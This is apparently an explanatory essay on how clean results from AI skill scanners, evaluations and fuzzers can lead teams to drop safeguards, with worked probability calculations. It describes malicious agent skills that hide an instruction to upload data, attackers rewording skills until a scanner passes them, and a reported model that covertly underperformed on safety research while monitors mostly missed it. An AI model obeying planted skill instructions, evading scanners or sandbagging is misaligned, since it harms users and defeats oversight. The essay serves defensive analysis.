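# Risk compensation when AI safety tools report no findings

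## What a clean result is and how it could make people less careful

Cisco's *Skill Scanner* is an open-source program that searches add-ons for AI agents, called skills, for malicious content. The first limitation in its documentation is "No findings ≠ no risk." Cisco explains that a scan without findings means only that the program detected no known threat patterns. In its *FAQ*, Cisco also says that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe, and that new kinds of attack may get past all of the program's detection methods.

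A clean result is a tool's report that it found no problem. Developers of AI systems get clean results from scanners that search code, evaluations that test a model on prepared tasks, and red-team exercises in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A clean result is often a fair reason to worry less, but it can lead people to give up another safeguard, such as human review or isolation, that would have caught what the tool missed. Researchers in road safety and public health study this pattern as risk compensation, which means taking more risk, or less care, because one feels better protected. In the worst case, people end up less safe with the tool than without it.

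### What the tools take in and what they report

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by reading files, running commands and using other software. A skill extends what the agent can do. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, describe a typical skill as a folder with a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. The agent follows the instructions with its own privileges, so whoever writes the skill gains some of the agent's access. In one of their examples, a skill for summarising tables of data ends by telling the agent to upload the table to an outside address, supposedly for validation. This attack requires no malicious code, because the instruction is written in ordinary English. In February 2026, researchers uncovered a campaign that had spread hundreds of malicious skills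 through ClawHub, a public catalogue.

A scanner examines a skill's files and reports a list of findings, usually with a severity for each and often with an overall verdict. By default, Cisco's scanner compares the files with patterns of known threats, checks compiled Python code and traces chains of shell commands. A language model analyses the meaning of the instructions only if the user turns that option on. So two users can both get a clean result for the table-summarising skill even though, for one of them, the scanner only matched the crucial sentence against patterns.

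An evaluation gives a model a set of questions or tasks and reports a score or a count of harmful responses. Another language model often does the grading. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, values this method for its scale and consistency but notes that it has limitations. A red team reports the attacks that worked. If it reports none, that means only that those people did not succeed with the time and access they had. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". They point out that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can change the outcome.

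Coverage is the share of the relevant problems, inputs or conditions that a tool examined. The scanning service that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers to business customers has clear gaps in coverage. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, it skips skills that were in the organisation before someone turned scanning on, and it looks only for third-party add-ons built to misuse their access. A badly written skill that accidentally deletes the wrong files is outside its scope. Gaps in red-teaming are harder to see. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population that testers had in mind and the population that uses the system, and locates many of the overlooked harms in languages other than English and in non-Western settings.

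The detection rate is the probability that a tool reports a problem that is there. Good coverage does not guarantee a high detection rate. In one test in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) with 100% scanner coverage, Cisco's scanner, in a local configuration, detected 2.5% of the malicious skills, and a rule-based version of NVIDIA's SkillSpector detected none. Each malicious skill that a scanner does not report is a miss. However, *MalSkillBench* (2026), *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and Yang and colleagues all reported detection rates of 85% or more for Cisco's scanner in other tests.

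| Test of Cisco's scanner | Settings | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | local, without a language model | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | default | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | with a language model | 85% | 67% |
| *MalSkillBench* | with a language model | 92.7% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | with a language model | 95.1% | 17.8% |

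The tests used different skills and different thresholds for raising an alarm, so the rows can't be used to rank the settings. They do show that "no findings" conveys little by itself, since a user could read those words after any of these scans. The last column matters because a scanner can reach a high detection rate by raising many false alarms. A clean result means something different when the tool flags half of everything it scans than when it rarely flags anything.

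A detector can also return a clean verdict after correctly identifying malicious behaviour. Yang and colleagues examined the failures of six detectors and found cases in which the detector had identified the malicious behaviour but still let the skill through, either because it rated the finding as too mild to block or because a language model that reviewed the findings dismissed it. The public display can leave out findings too. ClawHub's *Security Audits* defines "Pass" as no visible issue above low risk, and ClawHub omits low-confidence findings from its public summary.

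Residual risk is the risk that remains after a clean result. It includes the malicious skills the tool misses and everything outside its coverage. Its size also depends on how common malicious skills are, so working it out takes a probability calculation. Scanners disagree enough to show that this risk is rarely zero for any single tool. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 6,032 of those had a clean result from the other four. Many of these lone flags may well have been false alarms, but a user with one scanner has no way to tell.

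### A team with a clean scan

Suppose a team at an ordinary company wants its agent to use the table-summarising skill on customer records, and the scanner reports no findings. Until now the team has used four safeguards for every skill. A colleague reads all the files before installation (code review). The agent runs in a closed environment that blocks unknown outside addresses (isolation). It holds passwords and access keys only for the systems the task requires (limited credentials). Somebody logs what the agent does and looks at the logs (monitoring). All four take time or reduce convenience. Now that the team also has a scan, which of them should it keep?

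Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends much the same precautions: reading everything in the folder, running the scripts in a sandbox (a closed test environment), keeping credentials out of the skill's files, staying on a fixed version, and logging which skills the agent loads. Anthropic writes that scanning "complements, but doesn't replace" the review. Staying on a fixed version matters because a clean result applies only to the files that were scanned. If the agent always fetches the latest version, the team may soon be running something that nobody has checked.

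The four safeguards protect against the hidden upload in different ways. An attentive reader could spot the sentence, and isolation would stop the upload even if the reader missed it. Limited credentials would not protect this table, which the agent needs for its task, but they would keep the rest of the company's data out of reach. Monitoring would reveal the upload afterwards, possibly in time to limit the damage. The scan overlaps most with code review, because both examine the same text for the same thing. It is a poor substitute for isolation, which matters only when the scanner and the reader both get it wrong.

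Security engineers call this arrangement defence-in-depth. It uses several independent layers so that if one fails, the others still hold. The layers are no longer independent if someone removes isolation because a scan came back clean. If the scan missed a malicious skill, that one error both lets the skill in and leads to the removal of the isolation that could have stopped it.

### Four explanations for reduced care

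Say the team stops reading skills line by line. An observer cannot tell from this alone whether anything has gone wrong.

Reducing safeguards after a clean result may be justified. If a scanner reliably detects the attacks that a human reader would, and reading each skill takes a day, the team may do better to spend that day elsewhere. Evaluations can also provide good evidence, but only about some harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a clean run of 520 test prompts is substantial evidence against a harm that would appear in one prompt in 100, but almost none against a harm that would appear in one in 100,000. On this basis, a company could reasonably relax its filter for the common harm and keep its filter for the rare one.

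False reassurance is the mistake of believing that the risk is lower than the result justifies, perhaps because the team takes "no known patterns" to mean "no malicious content". This belief may not change what the team does, since an overconfident team may keep its isolation because company policy requires it.

In automation complacency, a reviewer looks less closely than they should because an automated system is also checking. The reviewer need not hold any particular belief about the skill being scanned, and may start skimming before the scan has finished, just because there is a scan.

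*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* defines risk compensation as one behaviour lowering the probability of a bad outcome and thereby inducing a second behaviour that raises it. For example, a team might give its agent the full customer database instead of a small extract because it now scans the agent's skills. This can happen without error or inattention. The definition doesn't specify how much of the benefit disappears, so a team could compensate a little and still be far safer than before. Risk homeostasis is the more ambitious hypothesis that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it.

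*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies the idea to the developers of AI agents. It argues that when a system can easily undo an agent's errors, developers may let the agent act with less assurance that its actions match what the user wanted. The developer gains speed, and other people bear the harm from the errors. This argument is based on incentives and has no measurement behind it. After a clean scan, too, whoever drops a safeguard may not be the one who bears the harm.

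Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Schneier's stricter wording in *Beyond Security Theater* covers only measures that make people feel safer without improving their security at all.

### From the result to the harm

A clean result does damage only if several things happen in order. The tool reports nothing, someone infers that the skill is safe, and people check less. Then someone drops a safeguard or exposes more to the agent, and total risk falls or rises as a result.

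Users can easily infer that a skill with no findings is safe, because products often label it that way. ClawHub's *Cisco AI Skill Scanner*, a listing for a skill that runs Cisco's program, labels zero findings "SAFE", then adds the more careful explanation that the scan detected no known threat patterns. The service in JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* sorts skills into safe, suspicious and malicious, with no category for skills that had no findings but may still be unsafe. Cisco's own sample code, on the same page as its warning, stores the outcome in a field named "is_safe". A company could write a script that installs every skill for which this field is true, without any person judging whether the skill is safe. With Anthropic's service, a skill that passes installs "with no extra message".

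When a warning system has not gone off, people can come to rely on that silence and act as if all is well. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* raises this problem for a service that would look for signs of illness in people's web searches. Users might stay at home because they assume the service will alert them when they need a doctor. But only around 16% of users had searched for their symptoms before diagnosis, so the service would have had nothing to examine for most people.

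The sequence can break at any step. A rule that someone must review every skill, whatever the scan finds, keeps people from relaxing safeguards because of a clean result. A reviewer who reads less may use the time saved to tighten the agent's permissions, which reduces total risk more than the scan alone would.

Whether the scanner helps overall depends on the offset, the share of a protection's benefit that changed behaviour takes away. Suppose malicious skills would harm the company ten times a year without the scanner and twice with it, if everything else stayed the same. The scanner would then prevent eight incidents a year. If the team drops isolation and has six incidents instead of two, it loses half of that benefit, so the offset is 50%. At ten incidents the offset is 100%, and beyond that the company would have been better off without the scanner. The benefit in this example comes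 entirely from the skills that the scanner blocks. A clean result does not make a skill any safer, but dropping a safeguard leaves the team more exposed to every malicious skill that the scanner missed.

### What would count as evidence

The first thing to measure is whether teams behave differently when they see a clean result. Researchers could give the same skill to many teams, show a clean scan to half of them and no scan to the rest, and record how long each team reads, what permissions it grants and whether it keeps the agent isolated. Skills that the scanner flagged make a bad comparison, because a warning makes people more careful and that might explain the difference. Comparing companies that scan with companies that do not is also risky, since cautious companies are probably more likely to buy a scanner. Health researchers have faced the same problem. *Effect of face-covering use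 on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* is a systematic review of whether people who cover their faces become less careful about other precautions, such as distancing and hand hygiene.

People may be justified in checking less after a clean result, so a study needs to measure the final rate of harm as well as how much they check. Serious incidents are rare, so researchers might have to plant harmless imitations of malicious skills and count how many reach the point where a real one would have done damage.

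*Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* shows why the count has to go that far and how much it has to cover. Circumcision lowers men's risk of infection, but there was concern that circumcised men would take more sexual risks. The trials found little or no such change, though intensive health education may have helped prevent it. In the mathematical models, riskier behaviour by only circumcised men and their partners had a small effect on the projected benefit for the population. At high levels of compensation, however, some women could face a greater individual risk even while infections fell overall. The benefit shrank substantially if riskier behaviour spread through the whole adult population, including uncircumcised men. The equivalent for the team with the clean scan would be to relax isolation for all its skills, including old ones that were never scanned.

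## How far a clean result should lower the estimated risk

Whether a team overreacts to a clean scan depends on how much the scan should have lowered its estimate of the risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer when the scanner's error rates are known. When an evaluation finds no failures, a related calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. Both calculations are short, but it is much harder to know whether numbers from a test still apply in use.

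### From error rates to a probability

Suppose 50 of 1,000 skills (5%) are malicious, and a scanner detects 80% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. It passes 10 malicious skills and 855 good ones. A clean result therefore lowers the estimated risk that a skill is malicious from 5% to about 1.2% (10 out of 865).

Now suppose attackers have moved to new methods, and the scanner detects only 20% of malicious skills. It misses 40, so about 4.5% of the 895 skills it reports as clean are malicious. The team would have estimated the risk at 5% without a scan, so a clean result, which looks the same on screen as before, should barely lower that estimate.

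In general, let p be the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the share of good skills that the scanner wrongly flags. Then:

probability that a clean skill is malicious = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator counts the malicious skills that pass, and the denominator counts all skills that pass. Equivalently, a clean result multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by (1 − d)/(1 − f). That factor is 0.22 in the first example and 0.89 in the second. If the scanner flags good and malicious skills at the same rate, the factor is 1 and a clean result does not change the odds.

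A clean result can also raise the estimated risk. In one test in *MaliciousSkillBench*, the scanner SkillFortify flagged 25.3% of malicious skills and 49.9% of harmless ones. For skills like those, a clean result should raise the estimated risk from 5% to 7.3%. A low number of alerts can mislead in the same way. *The Devil Wears Markdown* found that another scanner, OSS-Detect-Backdoor, raised an average of 11.7 alerts per harmless skill and 6.3 per malicious one.

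How far a clean result from Cisco's scanner should lower the estimated risk depends heavily on which published test one believes. The table shows the formula's result for each test, again assuming that 5% of skills are malicious. It also includes a test from *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), in which the scanner flagged 10 of 65 malicious skills and none of 13 harmless ones.

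| Test of Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills that pass | Harmless skills that pass | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaliciousSkillBench*, without a language model | 97.5% | 98.9% | 4.9% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 85% | 100% | 4.3% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown*, with a language model | 15% | 33% | 2.3% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown*, default | 9% | 45% | 1.0% |
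| *MalSkillBench*, with a language model | 7.3% | 63% | 0.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, with a language model | 4.9% | 82.2% | 0.3% |

A team could reasonably do much less checking if it trusts the bottom row, but it should change nothing if it trusts the top row.

The risk that remains after a clean result also depends on how many skills in the catalogue are malicious. If 30% are, a skill that the 80% scanner reports as clean still has an 8.7% chance of being malicious. That is higher than the chance for an unscanned skill from the catalogue in the first example.

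A single detection rate can also be an average across kinds of attack that the scanner detects at very different rates. Suppose half of the 50 malicious skills use known methods, which the scanner detects 80% of the time, and half use new methods, which it detects 20% of the time. It misses 5 skills with known methods and 20 with new ones. The risk after a clean result is 2.8%, but four in five of the remaining malicious skills now use new methods. The team therefore has most reason to keep the safeguards that work against unfamiliar attacks, such as isolation.

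There is some evidence of such mixtures. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* compared a detector that judges a skill's full content with one that first picks out suspicious passages. The first found 62% of 131 confirmed malicious skills and the second found 83%, and most of the difference was in disguised attacks. Both percentages are probably too high, because the 131 exclude any malicious skills that both detectors missed, and nobody counted those.

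Another clean result from the same scanner should lower the estimated risk little further. Yang and colleagues describe a skill called evilweather that adds an SSH public key, a credential that can give an outsider remote access. The detector's rules did not capture this behaviour, so repeat scans with the same rules will miss it too.

Whether to drop a safeguard depends on its cost as well as the remaining risk. Suppose isolating a skill costs $100 in staff time and prevents a loss of $20,000 if the skill is malicious. At a risk of 5%, isolation prevents an expected loss of $1,000. If a clean result lowers the risk to 1.2%, isolation still prevents an expected loss of $240, and it stays worth the money until the risk falls below 0.5%. A team that drops isolation at 1.2% has overreacted, even though the risk fell by more than three-quarters. If isolation cost $300 per skill, dropping it at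 1.2% would be right.

### No failures in 300 trials

An evaluation usually produces a count of failures, with no known detection rate. Say a developer sends a model 300 test prompts and gets no harmful answer. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^300. This is about 4.9% for p = 1% and lower for any higher p, so the upper limit on p is about 1% at 95% confidence.

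The same reasoning works for any number of trials n. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons at a time when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

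At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1%, which is compatible with the clean test of 300 prompts, means 10,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three million independent trials without a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure probability by number of queries, and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures after release. The total also depends on whether "failure" covers only harmful answers or also other cases where the model should have refused.

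The best estimate of the failure rate is below the upper limit. If the developer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the expected rate after 300 clean trials is 1/302, or about 3,300 failures a day. Stronger prior knowledge can change the estimate much more. If experience with very similar models, worth about 100,000 trials, suggests a rate of one in 100,000, then 300 clean trials lower the estimate only to one in 100,300. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such knowledge openly. It warns that a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire when someone uses it as the estimate in a later decision.

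The rule of three also assumes that every failure gets noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study with "zero events" to ask how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for adverse effects. If the grader in an AI evaluation recognises only half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles, from 1% to 2% in the example.

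The limit also assumes that trials are independent. A developer might reach 300 trials by sampling ten answers to each of 30 prompts. If answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, the test is closer to 30 trials than to 300, and the limit is closer to 10%. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a model's outputs are not always independent, and that testers who draw ten answers per prompt will normally miss an unsafe answer with a probability of one in a million.

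The most serious assumption is that the test resembles use. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which introduced the scanner SkillFortify, reported no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, with a 95% upper limit of 1.4% on the false alarm rate. In the later test in *MaliciousSkillBench*, the rate was 49.9%. The limit was calculated correctly, but the 270 skills were artificial examples written to contain nothing malicious, while real harmless skills often run other programs and connect to the internet. The SkillFortify paper had named real installations as the harder test. More artificial examples would have lowered the limit further without bringing it closer to the rate on real skills.

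### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced the problem of scale long before language models existed. Critical systems in civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement was this strict because fleets fly for so many hours. Even a system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that software meets such a requirement.

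If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, the chance of running another t hours without failure is e^(−λt). If every value of λ is equally plausible before testing, a clean test of t₀ hours makes high rates less plausible than low ones. Averaging over all rates, weighted by their new plausibility, then gives a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another t hours without failure.

Software that has run for t₀ hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failure. For example, after 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have even odds of a billion more hours, testers would need to see a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

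Someone with good reasons to trust the software could start from a more favourable belief, but then most of their final confidence comes from that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer tests software for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The observer must already put that chance at nearly 46% before the test, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

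Other kinds of evidence also provide limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, similar reasoning gives a one-in-twelve chance that it will fail the next time. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program, which may not match the program as it runs in practice. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even combining such evidence would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

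Developers can't solve this problem by fixing each fault they find, either. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that cause rare failures remain. A fix can also introduce a new fault, as can retraining a model, so a clean record from before either change no longer fully applies.

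Some engineers object that probabilities make no sense for design faults and encourage self-deception, and that developers should simply follow better practices. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that to show a practice is better, one must argue that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. They also updated their own position. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the test set-up was realistic and judged outcomes correctly. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish.

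Most AI products do not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, but a model used a million times a day reaches a billion uses in less than three years, so such rates matter for any harm that would be unacceptable even once. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the software's surroundings so that the software does not have to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants with stricter targets also needed separate safety mechanisms.

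### Residual risk when a fuzzer finds nothing

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or partly random inputs and records any crashes. Many fuzzing runs end without a crash. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed estimating the remaining risk with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species are still undiscovered. Each input corresponds to an animal, and its path through the program's code corresponds to the animal's species. If the fuzzer keeps finding paths that only one input has taken, there are probably many more that it hasn't found.

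The method rests on the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind as f₁/n, where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* demonstrates it with 2,000 simulated coded messages, each with a three-letter key. Of the keys, 802 appeared exactly once, so the estimate was 40.1%. Of 1,000 further messages, 41.2% had a key not seen in the first 2,000.

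Böhme applied the estimate to the fuzzer AFL, running on libjpeg-turbo, a software library for reading images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had come up only once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives about a 7 in a million chance that the next input takes a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up just once, so the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The expected wait for a new path had grown from a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

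This estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause a crash. No input so far has caused one, so any that did would count as a new kind. The chance of a crash may be far lower, since most new paths are harmless.

For random, independent inputs, the rule of three would give a tighter limit than the Good-Turing estimate. No crashes in 63.6 million inputs puts the upper limit at about 5 in 100 million. But the Good-Turing estimate also shows how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to reach. The rule of three gives the same limit for any two crash-free runs with the same number of inputs, even if one has stopped finding new paths and the other finds them every minute.

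Later work found that these estimates can be too high or too low. Many fuzzers adapt by concentrating on variations of inputs that reached new parts of the program, so the chance of hitting a particular fault rises during the run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might have needed to run the fuzzer many times longer to bring the actual risk down to that level.

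Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that Good-Turing can also greatly overestimate the risk. This happens when testers count individual pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input that enters a rarely used part of a program can reach a thousand new pieces at once. In their example, this raises the estimated probability from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Their alternative counts the inputs that reached unique pieces rather than the pieces themselves, and its estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. In tests on real programs, its typical error was one-fifth as large.

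These results come from ordinary software. To use Good-Turing in an AI evaluation, a developer would need a way to sort a model's answers into kinds, and answers have no natural equivalent of a path through code. The estimate would also hold only for prompts that the test could have generated, a restriction Böhme also states for fuzzers.

### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

When a language model shows no failures in a test, a tester can also learn from measuring how close it came to failing. A model that refuses a request once may comply on the five-hundredth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. It uses the highest of these probabilities in a small test to predict the highest among many more queries.

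The tester first estimates the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text. The tester then converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The tester fits that line to the ten highest scores and extends it. With 1,000 queries, those ten scores show how risk grows from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the extended line predicts the risk at the top 0.001%, about the worst query in 100,000.

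The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low can cause false reassurance. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% might mean anything from 0.1% to 10%.

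In another experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as an order to act as a medical assistant. They forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the questions were artificial, and a model's choice between two options may not reflect what it would do in open-ended work.

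Jones and colleagues also showed that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one. A developer who tests only the worst known prompt would miss this risk.

The method has limits. The line depends on just ten queries, so an unlucky sample can shift it. The researchers checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while a popular model receives billions of queries. Most importantly, they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

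### When attackers or models change

Attackers do change their approach. Cisco's scanner is open source, so an attacker can run it on a malicious skill and reword the skill until there are no findings. The scanner detects none of the skills made this way, whatever its detection rate on a benchmark. If all malicious skills were made this way and the scanner still flagged 10% of good ones, a clean result would raise the estimated risk slightly, from 5% to 5.5%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly limits estimates from fuzzing to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and use a fuzzer that is no more efficient.

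New models can also fail in ways that earlier tests did not look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. More trials of the old evaluations would have tightened the limit on the risk of the failures they tested for, but not on the risk of the new ones.

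Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so a clean evaluation may not carry over to ordinary use. Monitoring real work avoids part of this problem, but monitors also miss cases. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. If a monitor misses 90% of such cases and never raises a false alarm, the absence of an alert lowers the odds that a task contains the behaviour by only 10%.

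## How people interpret a tool that reports nothing

People who see a clean result seldom know the tool's error rates, so they have to guess what the result means. If a few agent skills in a catalogue carry warnings, someone browsing it might think that the others passed a check, or that nobody has checked them yet. The evidence about which interpretation people choose comes from studies of news headlines, image labels, websites and medical tests. None of these studies showed people a report from an AI safety tool, so their findings apply to scanners and evaluations only by analogy.

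### Headlines without a warning

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested how people judge false headlines that fact-checkers have not marked. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans each rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For one group, six of the 12 false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. The other group saw no tags.

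On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning tag lowered the average credibility rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But people who saw tags rated untagged false headlines slightly higher, at 0.229, than people in the group without tags. The average rating of true headlines also rose, from 0.530 to 0.542. This rise in the credibility of untagged headlines is called the implied truth effect. It was about a third as large as the effect of the warning, and both were small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the tag.

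The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp that was hard to overlook. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content online, said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. One group saw the stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another group saw both the "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the false headlines and a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones.

| Stamps in use | Unstamped false headlines that people would share | Participants who thought unstamped headlines had been verified |
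|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | not applicable |
| "FALSE" only | 36.2% | 38.3% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 26.9% | 16.0% |

The 38.3% had read instructions explaining that unchecked headlines would have no stamp either.

Pennycook and colleagues used Bayes' rule to show that a logical reader would also trust unstamped headlines more when some false ones are stamped. Half of the 32 headlines were true. Once 12 false ones had a stamp, 16 of the remaining 20, or 80%, were true. But readers also gave the four unstamped false headlines this extra trust. When "TRUE" stamps were used as well, four true and four false headlines were left unstamped, so a missing stamp was no longer evidence that a headline was true. The implied truth effect then disappeared, as the calculation predicts, and reversed slightly.

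How much extra trust is justified depends on coverage. If fact-checkers had checked only 10% of the headlines, about 53% of the unstamped ones would have been true, barely more than the original half. A reader who assumes they checked nearly all of them will trust the unstamped ones far too much. Pennycook and colleagues estimated that warnings increase belief in false news overall if they reach fewer than a third of false headlines, though the effect may be weaker when people realise that most headlines have not been checked. Similarly, if a catalogue shows warnings on bad skills but does not show which skills it has scanned, users can't tell whether a skill without a warning passed a scan or was never scanned.

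### Labels on AI-generated images

People seem to treat an "AI-generated" label on a picture as evidence about whether the claim next to it is true, although the label indicates only how the picture was made. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image.

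Participants more often believed false claims that came with human-made images, most of which had no label, when labels were in use (p = 0.002). They also became more doubtful of true claims illustrated with AI images. Labels did raise participants' chance of correctly judging a false claim that came with an AI image, from 82.1% to 84.9%. Across all posts, though, people with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

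In one group, every AI image had a label and no human-made image did. Yet 67.3% of that group said afterwards that they had noticed AI images without a label. The question itself may have suggested this to them. But if they did suspect that some labels were missing, the group as a whole still relied on the labels. Knowing in general that a tool misses things may therefore protect people only weakly against false reassurance.

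Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have assumed that the platform labels all false content, which would be an implied truth effect caused by misunderstanding the label. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context. In the second case, people draw no conclusion from a missing label but think less about the post. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

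By contrast, Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that AI labels on some headlines had no statistically significant effect on the others in two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that images may affect people differently from text. The effect may also have been too small to detect. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, a label lowered the ratings of the headline that carried it by only 0.11 points on a six-point scale. An implied truth effect a third of that size would raise the ratings of unlabelled headlines by about 0.04 points, which is what they measured. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.11, so their data are consistent with either a small effect or none.

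Another null result in the same paper is harder to explain this way. In one condition of the first experiment, Altay and Gilardi labelled every false headline as false. The labels lowered the ratings of those headlines by 0.56 points, a much larger effect, but the ratings of the unlabelled headlines did not rise significantly. All the unlabelled headlines were true, so participants would have been right to trust them more.

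Two other studies did find that labels affect unlabelled content. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users six real photographs and six AI images, and labelled three of the AI images for two of the three groups. Participants who saw labels rated the unlabelled images as more authentic by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of the label's direct effect. Much of this increase came from the real photographs, where extra trust does no harm. For unlabelled AI images alone, the increase was 0.011 and not significant, but the study was too small to determine whether there was an effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which labelling only some of the content made the rest seem more authentic.

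The studies suggest that people infer something from a missing warning, but usually not much. The largest effect came from the most conspicuous warning, the red stamp.

### The padlock and the trust seal

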